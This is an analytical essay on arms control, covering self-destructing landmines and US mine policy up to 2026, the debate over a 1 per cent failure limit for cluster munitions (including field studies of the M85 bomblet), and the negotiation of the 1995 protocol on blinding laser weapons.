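Later tests gave mixed results. An Army study in 2000 put the dud rate of the artillery-fired anti-tank mines at over 7 per cent with short-duration fuzes and over 10 per cent with long ones. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, but the testers recorded only one as a dud that could explode, and 24 had never armed. Disposal teams do not rely on the timers. Their procedure for Gator duds is to wait 22 days, the longest timer setting plus half, and then normally to blow them up from a distance.

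American commanders also had doubts about mines in 1991. They took 2.2 million to the Gulf and used about 5 per cent. A joint lessons-learned report said that they feared killing their own troops, partly because soldiers had so little training with mines. The services attributed no American casualties to American mines, although 142 casualties came from explosions of uncertain origin. They also had no evidence that the mines had affected the enemy. According to the Quaker lobby group FCNL (2021), General Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps, said in 1995 that he knew of no case, including the Gulf War, in which American mines had really channelled an enemy into a trap. Without records of their effect, the military case for the mines rests mostly on doctrine, though the mines may still have been useful.

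### American policy from 2004 to 2025

Successive U.S. presidents have disagreed about whether a short life makes an anti-personnel mine acceptable. Bill Clinton set 2006 as the goal for joining the Mine Ban Treaty. George W. Bush abandoned that goal and rejected the treaty in 2004, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In 2014 Barack Obama's administration declared that the United States again aspired to join. It gave up anti-personnel mines, including those with self-destruct timers, everywhere except the Korean peninsula.

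Donald Trump's first administration cancelled the Obama policy in January 2020. Commanders could then use anti-personnel or anti-vehicle mines anywhere, provided the mines were "non-persistent", meaning that they had both a self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivation feature. The Pentagon said it no longer needed to distinguish between the two types because every mine in its operational inventory had these features. Joe Biden's administration returned to the Korea-only rule in 2022, then made an exception in 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

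On 2 December 2025, a memo from the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, rescinded the Biden policy and set out an interim one. Secretary Pete Hegseth kept the ban on using persistent mines but removed the geographic limits. The heads of the regional military commands may authorise non-persistent mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". The 2020 policy used the same phrase, and a defence official who was asked that year what counted as exceptional answered that "war is exceptional".

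The interim policy is stricter than the protocol in one respect, because it requires every activated mine to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days, including hand-laid mines inside a fence and anti-vehicle mines. The policy also encourages the services to buy systems that soldiers can switch on and off remotely, which would restore some of the control that soldiers have over a command-fired Claymore.

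But the policy defines a persistent mine as one that lacks the two features. A mine whose timer often fails in desert heat still counts as non-persistent because it has a timer. A similar objection applies to the protocol, because its percentages describe how armies must design and build their mines. The interim policy relies on a stockpile testing programme to deal with poor performance.

Hegseth ordered officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. No final policy appears to have become public. A month after the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) still asked what the current policy was.

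### The canisters near Shiraz

The letter followed reports that US forces had used scatterable mines in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. On 26 March, Iranian media published photographs of metal canisters in and around Kafari, a village just south of Shiraz. *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that four munitions experts identified the canisters for *The Washington Post* as BLU-91/B mines, the anti-tank half of the Gator system. If the experts were right, this was the first known American use of scatterable anti-tank mines in a conflict since 1991.

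The mines were probably meant to stop mobile launchers from moving in and out of a reported missile base. The investigative group Bellingcat located at least three of them about two kilometres from the base's entrance. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*, thought such use would make sense, but warned that Iran could have planted captured mines or copies for propaganda. US Central Command declined to comment, but released photographs of an F-16 carrying what The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) identified as Gator dispensers. No other party to the war is known to own the system, so American use seems likely.

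The casualties are harder to confirm. One Iranian state agency reported at least one death and another reported several. Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist travelling with Iranian government representatives, photographed a bloodstain where witnesses told him a 31-year-old father had died. According to CBS News, Iranian state media said some canisters exploded after people handled them.

A BLU-91/B reacts to the magnetic signature of a large vehicle and lasts at most 15 days if its timer works. Neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor American policy would prohibit it. A Gator dispenser normally holds 22 anti-personnel mines and 72 anti-tank mines, but the photographs show only the anti-tank type. So on the available evidence, these mines were short-lived and designed for a lawful class of target, but they may still have killed a villager. Brian Castner, a weapons investigator at Amnesty International,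 pointed out that such mines can detonate when civilians move them and can self-destruct hours or days after they land. Human Rights Watch asked whether US forces had warned the population, as the protocol generally requires.

### The first month and the years after it

The American argument is mainly about what happens after the fighting. The 2020 statement said that the safeguards would prevent mines from threatening civilians "after a conflict ends", and the interim policy says that short-lived mines pose no long-term hazard. The effect of a time limit can be roughly estimated in mine-days, where one mine-day is one live mine on the ground for one day. If 10,000 persistent mines stay live for ten years, they produce 36.5 million mine-days. The same number of mines that only just met the protocol would produce at most about 425,000, a cut of almost 99 per cent, even with timers and batteries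 far worse than the Pentagon claims.

About 300,000 of those remaining mine-days fall in the first 30 days. Better timers and batteries would barely reduce them, though a shorter timer setting would. The calculation also ignores how many people are nearby, which matters a great deal when mines land beside a village.

Campaigners' case is strongest for the period when a mine is live. A live anti-personnel mine responds in the same way to a soldier and a child, even if it is set to destroy itself the following week. Patrick Leahy, a former senator who took part in the 1997 negotiations, called mines "inherently indiscriminate weapons" in a statement reported in the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. The Pentagon's answer is that commanders will take precautions and give warnings where they can. Those are rules about use, which depend on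 the judgement of whoever orders the mines dropped.

Critics also argue that old stocks fail unpredictably. The Army suspended one lot of artillery-fired anti-personnel mines after it failed a reliability test, which suggests that stored mines can fail and that testing catches some of them. According to the GAO, all US mines have used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design since 1970, so a fault in one type could appear in others. Ageing may well produce more duds than live mines, since a weak battery is more likely to leave a mine dead than armed. But a farmer can't tell a dud from a live mine, and has to keep out of the field until someone clears it.

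If the 1997 treaty had exempted mines that switch themselves off, it would have needed a maximum failure rate and some way of checking it. Even for one country's mines in Kuwait, the Pentagon and Congress's auditors could not agree whether the rate was one in 10,000 or closer to one in 100. Governments with cheaper timers would have claimed the same exemption, and an inspector can see a tripwire far more easily than predict whether a timer will work after twenty years in storage. The drawback of a complete ban is that governments wanting even a 48-hour anti-personnel mine must stay outside the treaty, where they have no duty to destroy their stocks of any other kind.

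## Cluster munitions and the rejected one per cent failure limit

The Pentagon defends self-destructing mines on the grounds that few stay live. In 2007 and 2008 several governments made a similar argument for cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. They wanted a new treaty to exempt any type whose explosives destroyed themselves or failed less than 1 per cent of the time. The resulting treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, has no failure limit. It exempts a much smaller group of weapons, defined partly by features an inspector can count or weigh.

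### Two harms from one shell

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket, missile or bomb that opens above its target and releases smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes an Israeli artillery shell that carries 49 M85 bomblets, each weighing 292 grams. A time fuze opens the shell 400 to 600 metres above the ground. A small charge pushes the bomblets out of the back, and the shell's spin scatters them over as much as three hectares. Each bomblet fires a jet of copper that can pierce about ten centimetres of armour, and throws out about 1,200 fragments.

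With such a shell, gunners do not need to know exactly where the enemy is. *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a 2014 introduction to the treaty by Riordan, a New Zealand military judge, describes another advantage. A single bomb leaves one crater in an airstrip, which the enemy can soon fill, whereas a cluster munition may leave hundreds. But the same spread causes the first of the weapon's two harms, because the bomblets hit any civilians in the area as well as soldiers.

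The second harm comes from bomblets that fail to explode and can go off years later, when someone hoes a field or picks one up. Around 270 million bomblets fell on Laos between 1964 and 1973, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026), and roughly 30 per cent failed, leaving an estimated 80 million behind.

A limit on the failure rate addresses only the harm from bomblets left unexploded after an attack. Even a perfectly reliable bomblet explodes wherever it lands, and better fuzes slightly increase the number of explosions during the attack because fewer bomblets fail.

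### The case for a technical fix

Norway opened the negotiations in February 2007 outside the CCW, whose members had failed for five years to agree even on a mandate to negotiate a ban. The war in Lebanon the previous summer had changed many governments' minds. Israel had fired as many as four million bomblets into the country, and the centre coordinating clearance in the south estimated that about a quarter had failed to explode. The governments that met in Oslo set out to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording left open whether every type caused such harm.

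Almost all of these governments were willing to give up older bomblets that had no self-destruct mechanism. Britain circulated a draft that would have banned only submunitions without a "fail-safe mechanism". Other governments wanted to require both a self-destruct mechanism and a maximum failure rate, such as 1 per cent. Their case was reasonable, because much of the contamination came from old American designs, and newer ones had failure rates below 1 or 2 per cent in manufacturers' tests. An exemption might also persuade more countries that owned cluster munitions to join the treaty. Australia warned at the final conference that too broad a ban might lead armies to develop other weapons that harmed civilians more.

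The M85 was the best evidence for this position. Israel Military Industries had developed it to avoid the high failure rates of American bomblets, and it was widely considered the most reliable of its kind. It was the only self-destructing bomblet with a documented combat record. Britain fired 102,802 in Iraq in 2003, assuming that 0.74 per cent would fail, and Israel used them in Lebanon.

### The M85 on a gravel range

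King (a former British bomb disposal officer), Dullum (a Norwegian defence scientist) and Østern (of Norwegian People's Aid) compared the M85's test results with what clearance teams found in Lebanon.

The M85 bomblet has two ways to explode. As it falls, a ribbon unfurls, drags against the spin and unscrews a striker. This frees a slide, which the spin pushes sideways until a detonator sits beneath the striker, arming the bomblet. On landing, the striker should hit the detonator. If that fails, a slow-burning delay, lit while the slide was moving, should fire the detonator. It should do so 15 seconds after it is lit, which is usually five to seven seconds after the bomblet lands.

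The backup fuze works only if the bomblet has armed, and it uses the same detonator as the main fuze. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before either fuze can operate. For example, the ribbon may tear off or tangle with another bomblet's, or the edge of a neighbouring bomblet may crimp the slot that the slide moves through.

The Norwegian government had set itself a 1 per cent failure limit and believed that its M85 bomblets met it, until news emerged of an earlier test in which 2.04 per cent failed. In a new trial in 2006, the army fired 192 shells at Hjerkinn, a firing range in the mountains where acoustic and optical sensors record every detonation. Of the 9,408 bomblets in the shells, 104 failed, a rate of 1.11 per cent.

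That average combines a bomblet failure rate of 0.92 per cent with a weaker propellant charge and 1.47 per cent with a stronger one. A stronger charge makes the shell spin faster, which puts more stress on the bomblets as they leave it. An army that tested only the weaker charge could have announced that its stock met the one per cent limit.

The trial also provided very little data on the self-destruct device. Hjerkinn's surface is hard gravel, on which the impact fuze nearly always works, so the backup was needed only 35 times. It worked 26 times and failed nine. Without the self-destruct device, the failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11. The sample is small, as noted in the study, but in earlier Norwegian tests the device also worked only 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

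Such a backup would matter much more on mud, snow or thick vegetation. Suppose a soft landing stops the impact fuze from working in 20 per cent of armed bomblets. A backup that fails a quarter of the time would leave 5 per cent of all armed bomblets unexploded, even though the same device had helped keep the failure rate near 1 per cent on gravel.

### Eight shells in Lebanon

Israel did not disclose how many M85s it had fired or where, so the researchers worked out the totals from debris. They identified 19 places where the bomblets had landed and studied six in detail. At four of these, a specially trained team searched both the surface and the soil beneath it. The researchers counted empty shells and detached base sections to establish how many shells had opened, multiplied that number by the 49 bomblets in each shell, and compared the result with the number of duds. Three sites had enough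 evidence for a firm failure rate.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Published failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The counting rules mostly made the M85 look more reliable. At the first site there were probably three shells, which would put the failure rate near 13 per cent. At the third, another three shells had opened too low or hit the ground unopened, and the researchers left out the 43 duds from those shells. If those duds are included, a quarter of all the bomblets at that site failed.

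Eight shells are still a small sample, and they were not chosen at random. Clearance groups had reported these sites because they contained duds, so a shell whose bomblets had all exploded would not have entered the study. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study and cleared the sites, was also campaigning for a ban. *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities*, a presentation to negotiators by Østern, includes a lower estimate from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which thought a failure rate of 5 to 10 per cent likely and found little to support one as low as 1 per cent. At another site, a clearance charity estimated 1.5 to 3 per cent after a brief visit but recommended a fuller search.

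So 10 per cent may be too high as an average for Lebanon. But the choice of sites cannot explain the whole gap. If every M85 had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of finding 17 or more duds among 147 bomblets would be less than one in a trillion. The bomblets in a shell share its spin and age, so their failures are not independent, which is another reason to distrust an average from a test range.

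Field conditions are not a good explanation for the gap either. The study describes the Lebanese terrain as mostly hard and lightly vegetated, the bomblets as well stored, and the Israeli gun crews as under little stress. Spin, which increases with muzzle velocity, is a better candidate. Norway's guns fired the shells at no more than 791 metres per second, while the longer barrels that Israel also has can reach 930. Crews usually fire this long-range type of shell with strong charges, although nobody outside the Israeli army knows which charges it used.

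Backup fuzes also failed in Lebanon. About half of the duds from normally opened shells there were armed, which means that both fuzes had failed, compared with nine of the 104 duds in Norway. Burning delays deteriorate with age, and the Israeli bomblets were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, but the researchers doubted that this made much difference. Part of the gap remains unexplained, which is a serious problem for a rule that depends on tests, because nobody could have corrected the Norwegian result in advance to predict the Lebanese one.

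### Armed and unarmed duds

Some manufacturers and governments preferred a different measure, the "hazardous" or "dangerous" dud rate, which counts only duds that have armed. In May 2007 Germany proposed a CCW protocol that would stop the use of cluster munitions with a dangerous dud rate of 1 per cent or more.

This limit, which counts only armed duds, is far easier to meet. King and colleagues give the example of a test in which 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail, 35 of them armed. The failure rate is 7 per cent, but the hazardous dud rate is 0.7 per cent, so the weapon passes. By the same measure, Norway's M85s had a rate of about 0.1 per cent in the trial that had put them over the national limit. In a letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, the manufacturer claimed a hazardous dud rate of 0.06 per cent and compared it with 20 to 40 per cent for American bomblets, though the American figures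 evidently covered all duds.

Unarmed duds can explode when handled roughly, although the measure is based on the assumption that they are safe. Norwegian defence scientists put unarmed duds from the 2006 trials into cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected to confirm that the duds were safe, but 18 of 93 M85s exploded, as did 14 of 40 bomblets of a German type. Jolts and vibration had restarted the arming sequence. In a separate test, one light hammer blow sometimes armed inert M85s.

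Unarmed duds may well be less sensitive than armed ones. Half an hour in a cement mixer is harsh treatment, and only 2.4 per cent of the M85s exploded when dropped 12 metres onto steel in tests. But a child who finds a bomblet can't be expected to check the position of its slide, and a clearance team has to deal with every dud. According to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, negotiators in 2008 widely agreed that the term was misleading.

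### What 1 per cent proves and what it leaves

Testing for a failure rate below 1 per cent looks cheap at first. If a bomblet fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* bomblets in a row all work is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers need a run of successes so long that a type with a rate of exactly 1 per cent would achieve it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

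0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a bomblet type fails less than 1 per cent of the time, a test needs 299 bomblets without a failure, or seven M85 shells. With one failure it needs 473 bomblets, and with three it needs 773. A test of 10,000 bomblets can have at most 83 duds and still support the claim. Norway's 104 duds were too many. The 0.92 per cent result with the weaker charge would not have been enough either, because a type with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent would do at least that well about three times in ten.

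299 successes on gravel establish a failure rate only for gravel. A test that covered four kinds of ground, three charges and three ages of bomblet would have 36 combinations, and establishing the rate for each would take at least 10,764 bomblets, even if none failed. Someone would then have to search the mud and undergrowth for duds. King and colleagues doubted that many governments or manufacturers would accept the common test rules and outside checks that such a limit would need.

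Even a true rate of 1 per cent leaves many duds, because armies fire so many bomblets:

| Bomblets fired | Duds at 1% | Duds at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 49 (one M85 shell) | 0.49 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 (roughly Britain's total in Iraq in 2003) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 million (all types, Lebanon in 2006) | 40,000 | 400,000 |

At a 1 per cent failure rate, about four M85 shells in every ten would leave at least one dud. In practice, Britain probably left many more than 1,000 duds around Basra. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered two or three per shell, and sometimes four, which implies a total of between 4,000 and 8,000. Human Rights Watch thought the promised reliability had also made British forces less careful with the weapon.

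### Five conditions and no failure rate

The final conference, the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, met in Dublin in May 2008. Its *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) shows that about a dozen governments still wanted no exemption for explosive submunitions a week into the talks. Jamaica's delegate doubted that any cluster munition caused "acceptable" harm. Denmark and Finland considered an exemption necessary, and Canada denied that every existing or future type was inherently indiscriminate.

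The compromise is in Article 2. *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc*, a schedule of British law, reproduces it. The article defines a cluster munition broadly, as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It then excludes flares, smoke, air-defence munitions and devices with electrical or electronic effects. Paragraph 2(c) also excludes any munition that meets all five of its conditions "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions".

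The treaty does not list weapons by name. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS meet the conditions. Both are artillery shells that release two submunitions, which scan the ground for a vehicle as they descend. The American CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small warheads with their own sensors, does not meet the conditions.

| Condition in Article 2(2)(c) | What it stands in for | SMArt 155 and BONUS | CBU-105 | M85 shell |
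|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Size of the area hit and number of duds | Yes | No | No |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Same, and a barrier to miniature versions | Yes | No | No |
| Each designed to detect and engage a single target object | Discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Persistence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Persistence if self-destruction fails | Yes | Yes | No |

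Spain called the limit on the number of submunitions arbitrary, and it is, in the sense that nothing changes between nine and ten. The 400-gram limit of 1868 was arbitrary in the same way. But capping the number of submunitions limits the harm even when they fail more often than expected. A shell with two submunitions that failed 20 per cent of the time would leave 0.4 duds on average, fewer than an M85 shell that achieved the 1 per cent failure rate its makers promised.

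Norway proposed the weight condition and expected it to prohibit most of the harmful types. The Red Cross supported it as a safeguard in case manufacturers found other ways to make up for the limit on numbers. A heavy submunition is also harder for a child to carry off, and leaves or soft soil are less likely to cushion its fall. Finland objected that fixed numbers and weights could not take account of future technology, but the Red Cross thought the weight condition would "future-proof" the treaty.

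The third condition requires the submunition to look for a target instead of exploding wherever it falls. The wording, "designed to detect and engage", concerns the submunition's purpose and sets no standard for how often the sensor must pick the right vehicle. The last two conditions require features similar to the timer and battery in American scatterable mines. Slovakia thought the word "electronic" was too selective. The word does exclude the M85, whose self-destruct delay burns instead of running on a battery.

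Venezuela objected that there was no evidence that a munition meeting all the criteria would not be indiscriminate. The objection was fair, and the final text includes no performance test to answer it. Austria wanted a definition based on effects, with a duty to report on new weapons, and Canada noted that members could amend the treaty later. The five conditions work mainly because they apply together. A submunition whose sensor mistakes a bus for a tank can still kill everyone on board, but a shell can carry at most nine submunitions, which limits the number of such errors.

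The rule affected weapons with self-destruct devices. France's Ogre shell held 63 self-destructing submunitions of 244 grams each and covered at least a hectare. France withdrew the shell from service in connection with signing the treaty, according to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009).

### The failure limit outside the treaty

The United States, Russia, China and other major military powers did not join the convention, so CCW members tried to agree on weaker rules that might include them. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2010) copied the five conditions of Article 2(2)(c), but added a separate exemption for any cluster munition that left no more than 1 per cent unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". That wording covers battlefield conditions, but the draft set no method for testing whether a munition met the limit.

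The draft also permitted any cluster munition whose submunitions had a single effective safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism. The M85, which meets none of the convention's five conditions, would probably have stayed legal under the draft. The protocol would have immediately banned types without such a safeguard if they were made before 1980, but let governments delay giving up newer ones for up to 12 years.

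Supporters argued that even these rules would remove many old weapons from countries that had accepted no limits. Opponents, many of them members of the convention, did not want a second treaty that would make cluster munitions look acceptable again. The CCW's review conference in November 2011 ended without agreement on a protocol.

The United States had already adopted the 1 per cent limit in a 2008 Pentagon policy, which was to apply to all cluster munitions its forces used after 2018. In November 2017 the Pentagon abandoned that deadline because it had too few replacements, and allowed commanders to keep using older stocks. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine artillery shells with older bomblets. The Pentagon put their failure rate at no more than 2.35 per cent. King and colleagues had found that bomblets without self-destruct devices had long been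 claimed to fail 2 to 6 per cent of the time, but that clearance organisations later reported rates of 10 to 30 per cent or more.

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the convention, and in March 2025 it became the first member to do so. Its main concern was Russia, but it also revived the technical argument for cluster munitions. A new foreword to the 2025 edition of Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007) cites Lithuania's notice and quotes claims of "significant advancements" since 2008, including better self-destruct mechanisms. The charity replied that no cluster munition on the market or in development would meaningfully change the study's conclusions.

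The foreword contains no new test data to support that statement. But anyone who claims that the newer devices are better would, like the M85's makers, need to show results from somewhere other than a hard, flat range. Norwegian People's Aid also answered the common remark that every weapon leaves some duds. If 10 per cent of 500 ordinary missiles failed, they would leave 50 duds. If each missile instead carried 950 submunitions with the same failure rate, they would leave 47,500. The charity's recommended alternatives include sensor-fuzed weapons, the group that the five conditions permit.

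Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but the country now produces them again under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). The group was summarising *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, an annual survey by campaigners, which found no confirmed use, production or transfer by any country after joining the convention. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which are not members, had all used the weapon recently.

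The convention's 112 members held a review conference in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026. The draft declaration, *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026), expressed deep regret at Lithuania's exit and described all cluster munitions as prohibited "without exceptions". That wording is consistent with Article 2, because a shell that meets the five conditions is not legally a cluster munition. The conference also produced a new five-year action plan, which goes further than earlier ones on climate and the environment, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026).

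The M85 may be back in use. After the conference, the head of Cambodia's demining agency said that Thai forces had fired six to seven million submunitions, including M85s, into his country (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use*, 2026). That would be more than Israel fired into Lebanon, but the figure comes from one side of a border conflict.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and 87 per cent of the casualties were civilians. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and leftover submunitions caused 117, so a zero failure rate would have prevented only about one casualty in nine that year. The proportion partly reflects the war in Ukraine, where 927 of the casualties occurred. Leftover submunitions harm people over a longer period than attacks do, and in Laos they still kill and injure people more than 50 years after the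 bombing.

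## Blinding lasers and the test of design purpose

In October 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers built to blind people. Hardly any army had deployed such lasers, whereas armies had stockpiled landmines and cluster munitions for decades by the time governments negotiated bans on them. But armies had relied on other lasers to measure distances since the mid-1960s, and many tanks, ships and aircraft used lasers to guide bombs and missiles. Some of those lasers could also blind people, so the negotiators defined the banned variant by what its designers meant it to do.

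The overlap arises because the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light (wavelengths of about 400 to 1,400 nanometres) onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, notes that some lasers can damage the eye in a fraction of a second. The rangefinder on the American M1 tank works at 1,064 nanometres, and Dazer, a prototype American laser weapon, worked at 755, both within the dangerous range.

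### Four short articles

Article 1 of the CCW Review Conference's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), known as Protocol IV, forbids governments to use laser weapons whose designers specifically meant them to blind people permanently, whether that is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. The article protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. It also forbids governments to transfer such weapons to anyone.

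Article 2 applies to military lasers in general and requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training their forces. Under Article 3, the prohibition does not cover blinding that is "an incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Article 4 defines permanent blindness.

If a tank gunner measures the distance to a truck with a laser rangefinder and the beam blinds the driver, Article 1 does not apply, because nobody designed the rangefinder to blind, and Article 3 excuses the injury as incidental. The gunner's government may still have breached Article 2 if it never trained him to avoid such accidents. If he deliberately aims at the driver's eyes, the rangefinder is still not a banned weapon. Article 3 no longer excuses the injury, but no article plainly forbids what he did, even though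 the negotiators had started with a rule that would have.

### From banning an act to banning a device

According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck was deputy head of the legal division of the ICRC, which campaigned for the ban. *Commentary on Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1998) notes that her account of the talks differs in places from that of W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer.

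In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser did not cause unnecessary suffering. Their opinion, which appears in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, also cited Sweden's failed proposals for a new rule as an acknowledgement that such use was legal, arguing that nobody would need a new rule if it were already illegal. That doesn't follow, since Sweden thought that blinding lasers broke existing law and wanted a treaty because other governments doubted it, as Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* explains.

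Opponents of a ban also argued that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Peters, who attended the negotiations for Human Rights Watch, answers that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within 50 days, but soldiers blinded by lasers never do. An army could also blind its enemies and then shoot them.

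In August 1994 Sweden proposed a ban on using laser beams against people "with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging the eyesight". The ICRC's draft began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have covered any weapon. Several governments would accept a ban on blinding only if it named lasers. In January 1995 the chairman of the preparatory talks offered a compromise with two prohibitions, one on using laser beams to blind people as a method of warfare and one on laser weapons "primarily designed to blind". Twenty-five countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed one.

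### Two lasers close to sale

That spring the Chinese arms company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet said that a major application was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The American counterpart was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. Its manufacturer described its main task as detecting and jamming optical equipment, but a 1994 Army legal review showed that it could burn out retinas at up to 3,000 feet (about 900 metres), according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

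Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten such American programmes. The military described all of them as weapons against equipment, such as binoculars and infrared sensors, but all could apparently also blind people.

A purpose test treats Norinco's laser and the American one differently, mainly because Norinco advertised that its laser could blind people. *Commentary on Protocol IV* cites two lawyers who predicted that after the ban "such advertising can be expected to cease", and calls their prediction even more disturbing than the advertisement. A seller can change its advertising without changing the laser, and laws that test purpose give sellers of AI image generators the same incentive to change their advertising rather than their product.

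American policy changed in the summer of 1995. Doswald-Beck credits Human Rights Watch's report, press coverage and the ICRC's lobbying with prompting a high-level review at the Pentagon. In July, 51 members of Congress signed a letter urging support for a ban. The military still awarded a $16.8 million contract on 31 August for 50 LCMS units and 25 training versions, part of a $275 million plan to buy about 2,500. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would prohibit the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS on 5 October. Norinco appears to have withdrawn its laser too.

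### "Primarily", "specifically" or "exclusively"

The conference opened in Vienna in late September, and Perry's wording became the basis of Article 1. Delegates disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The Americans said it covered a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred the earlier draft's "primarily". The ICRC's delegate argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word that would also be hard to translate, and urged the conference to write the American meaning into the text. This led to the phrase about a sole function or one of several functions.

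| What the designers intended | "Exclusively" | "Primarily" | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to blind people | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Mainly to blind people, and also to jam gun sights | Legal | Banned | Banned |
| Mainly to jam gun sights, and also to blind people | Legal | Legal | Banned |
| Only to jam gun sights, with a beam that can blind | Legal | Legal | Legal |

The adopted wording is the strictest of the three, but it still depends on intention. Nobody proposed to describe the banned laser's technical characteristics, such as its power or wavelength. The ICRC thought this would be extremely difficult and would delay the protocol.

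Negotiators dropped the other prohibition, on the act of blinding. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Britain said it would have to restrict its use of ordinary lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that delegates should worry about potential victims rather than potential war criminals. It proposed a ban on ordering soldiers to blind people with lasers, but China objected that this would not cover soldiers who acted on their own initiative. After several more drafts and informal talks late on 3 October, negotiators replaced the prohibition with a duty on governments to take precautions.

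Doswald-Beck argues that Article 2 still clearly rules out orders to blind people. A US Army legal analysis in November 1995 read the protocol much more narrowly, maintaining that the conference had banned using lasers to blind soldiers en masse but not to blind an individual soldier. Perry rejected this in May 1996, writing that the ban on using lasers designed to blind also covered their use against individuals. His letter settled the matter for purpose-built weapons, but not for a soldier who deliberately uses a rangefinder to blind someone.

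Ten governments also wanted to ban production. Four governments objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. Inspections would also have been unusually difficult because an inspector in a laser factory would need to find out what the designers intended. Austria successfully argued for a ban on transfers, since a party might otherwise supply a country that had not joined. The protocol therefore lets a government build and store blinding lasers but not use or transfer them. Perry said the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using".

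### A number for blindness

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable loss of vision that is "seriously disabling", and equates serious disability with eyesight worse than 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees from 200 feet. The United States had proposed a threshold of 20/400, which would have excluded some severe injuries.

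The ICRC brought a specialist in laser injuries, Professor Marshall, to Vienna. He told delegates that this scale measures how blurred a person's vision is, and that the World Health Organization had based its definitions largely on its work with cataracts. A laser destroys parts of the retina and would very likely destroy central vision, leaving no sharpness to measure. He and a United Nations adviser, Sir John Wilson, recommended describing the disability instead of using a figure. A few delegations insisted on a figure so that they could establish whether someone had violated the protocol, and one added that its weapons designers needed one too. The conference adopted both a description and a figure.

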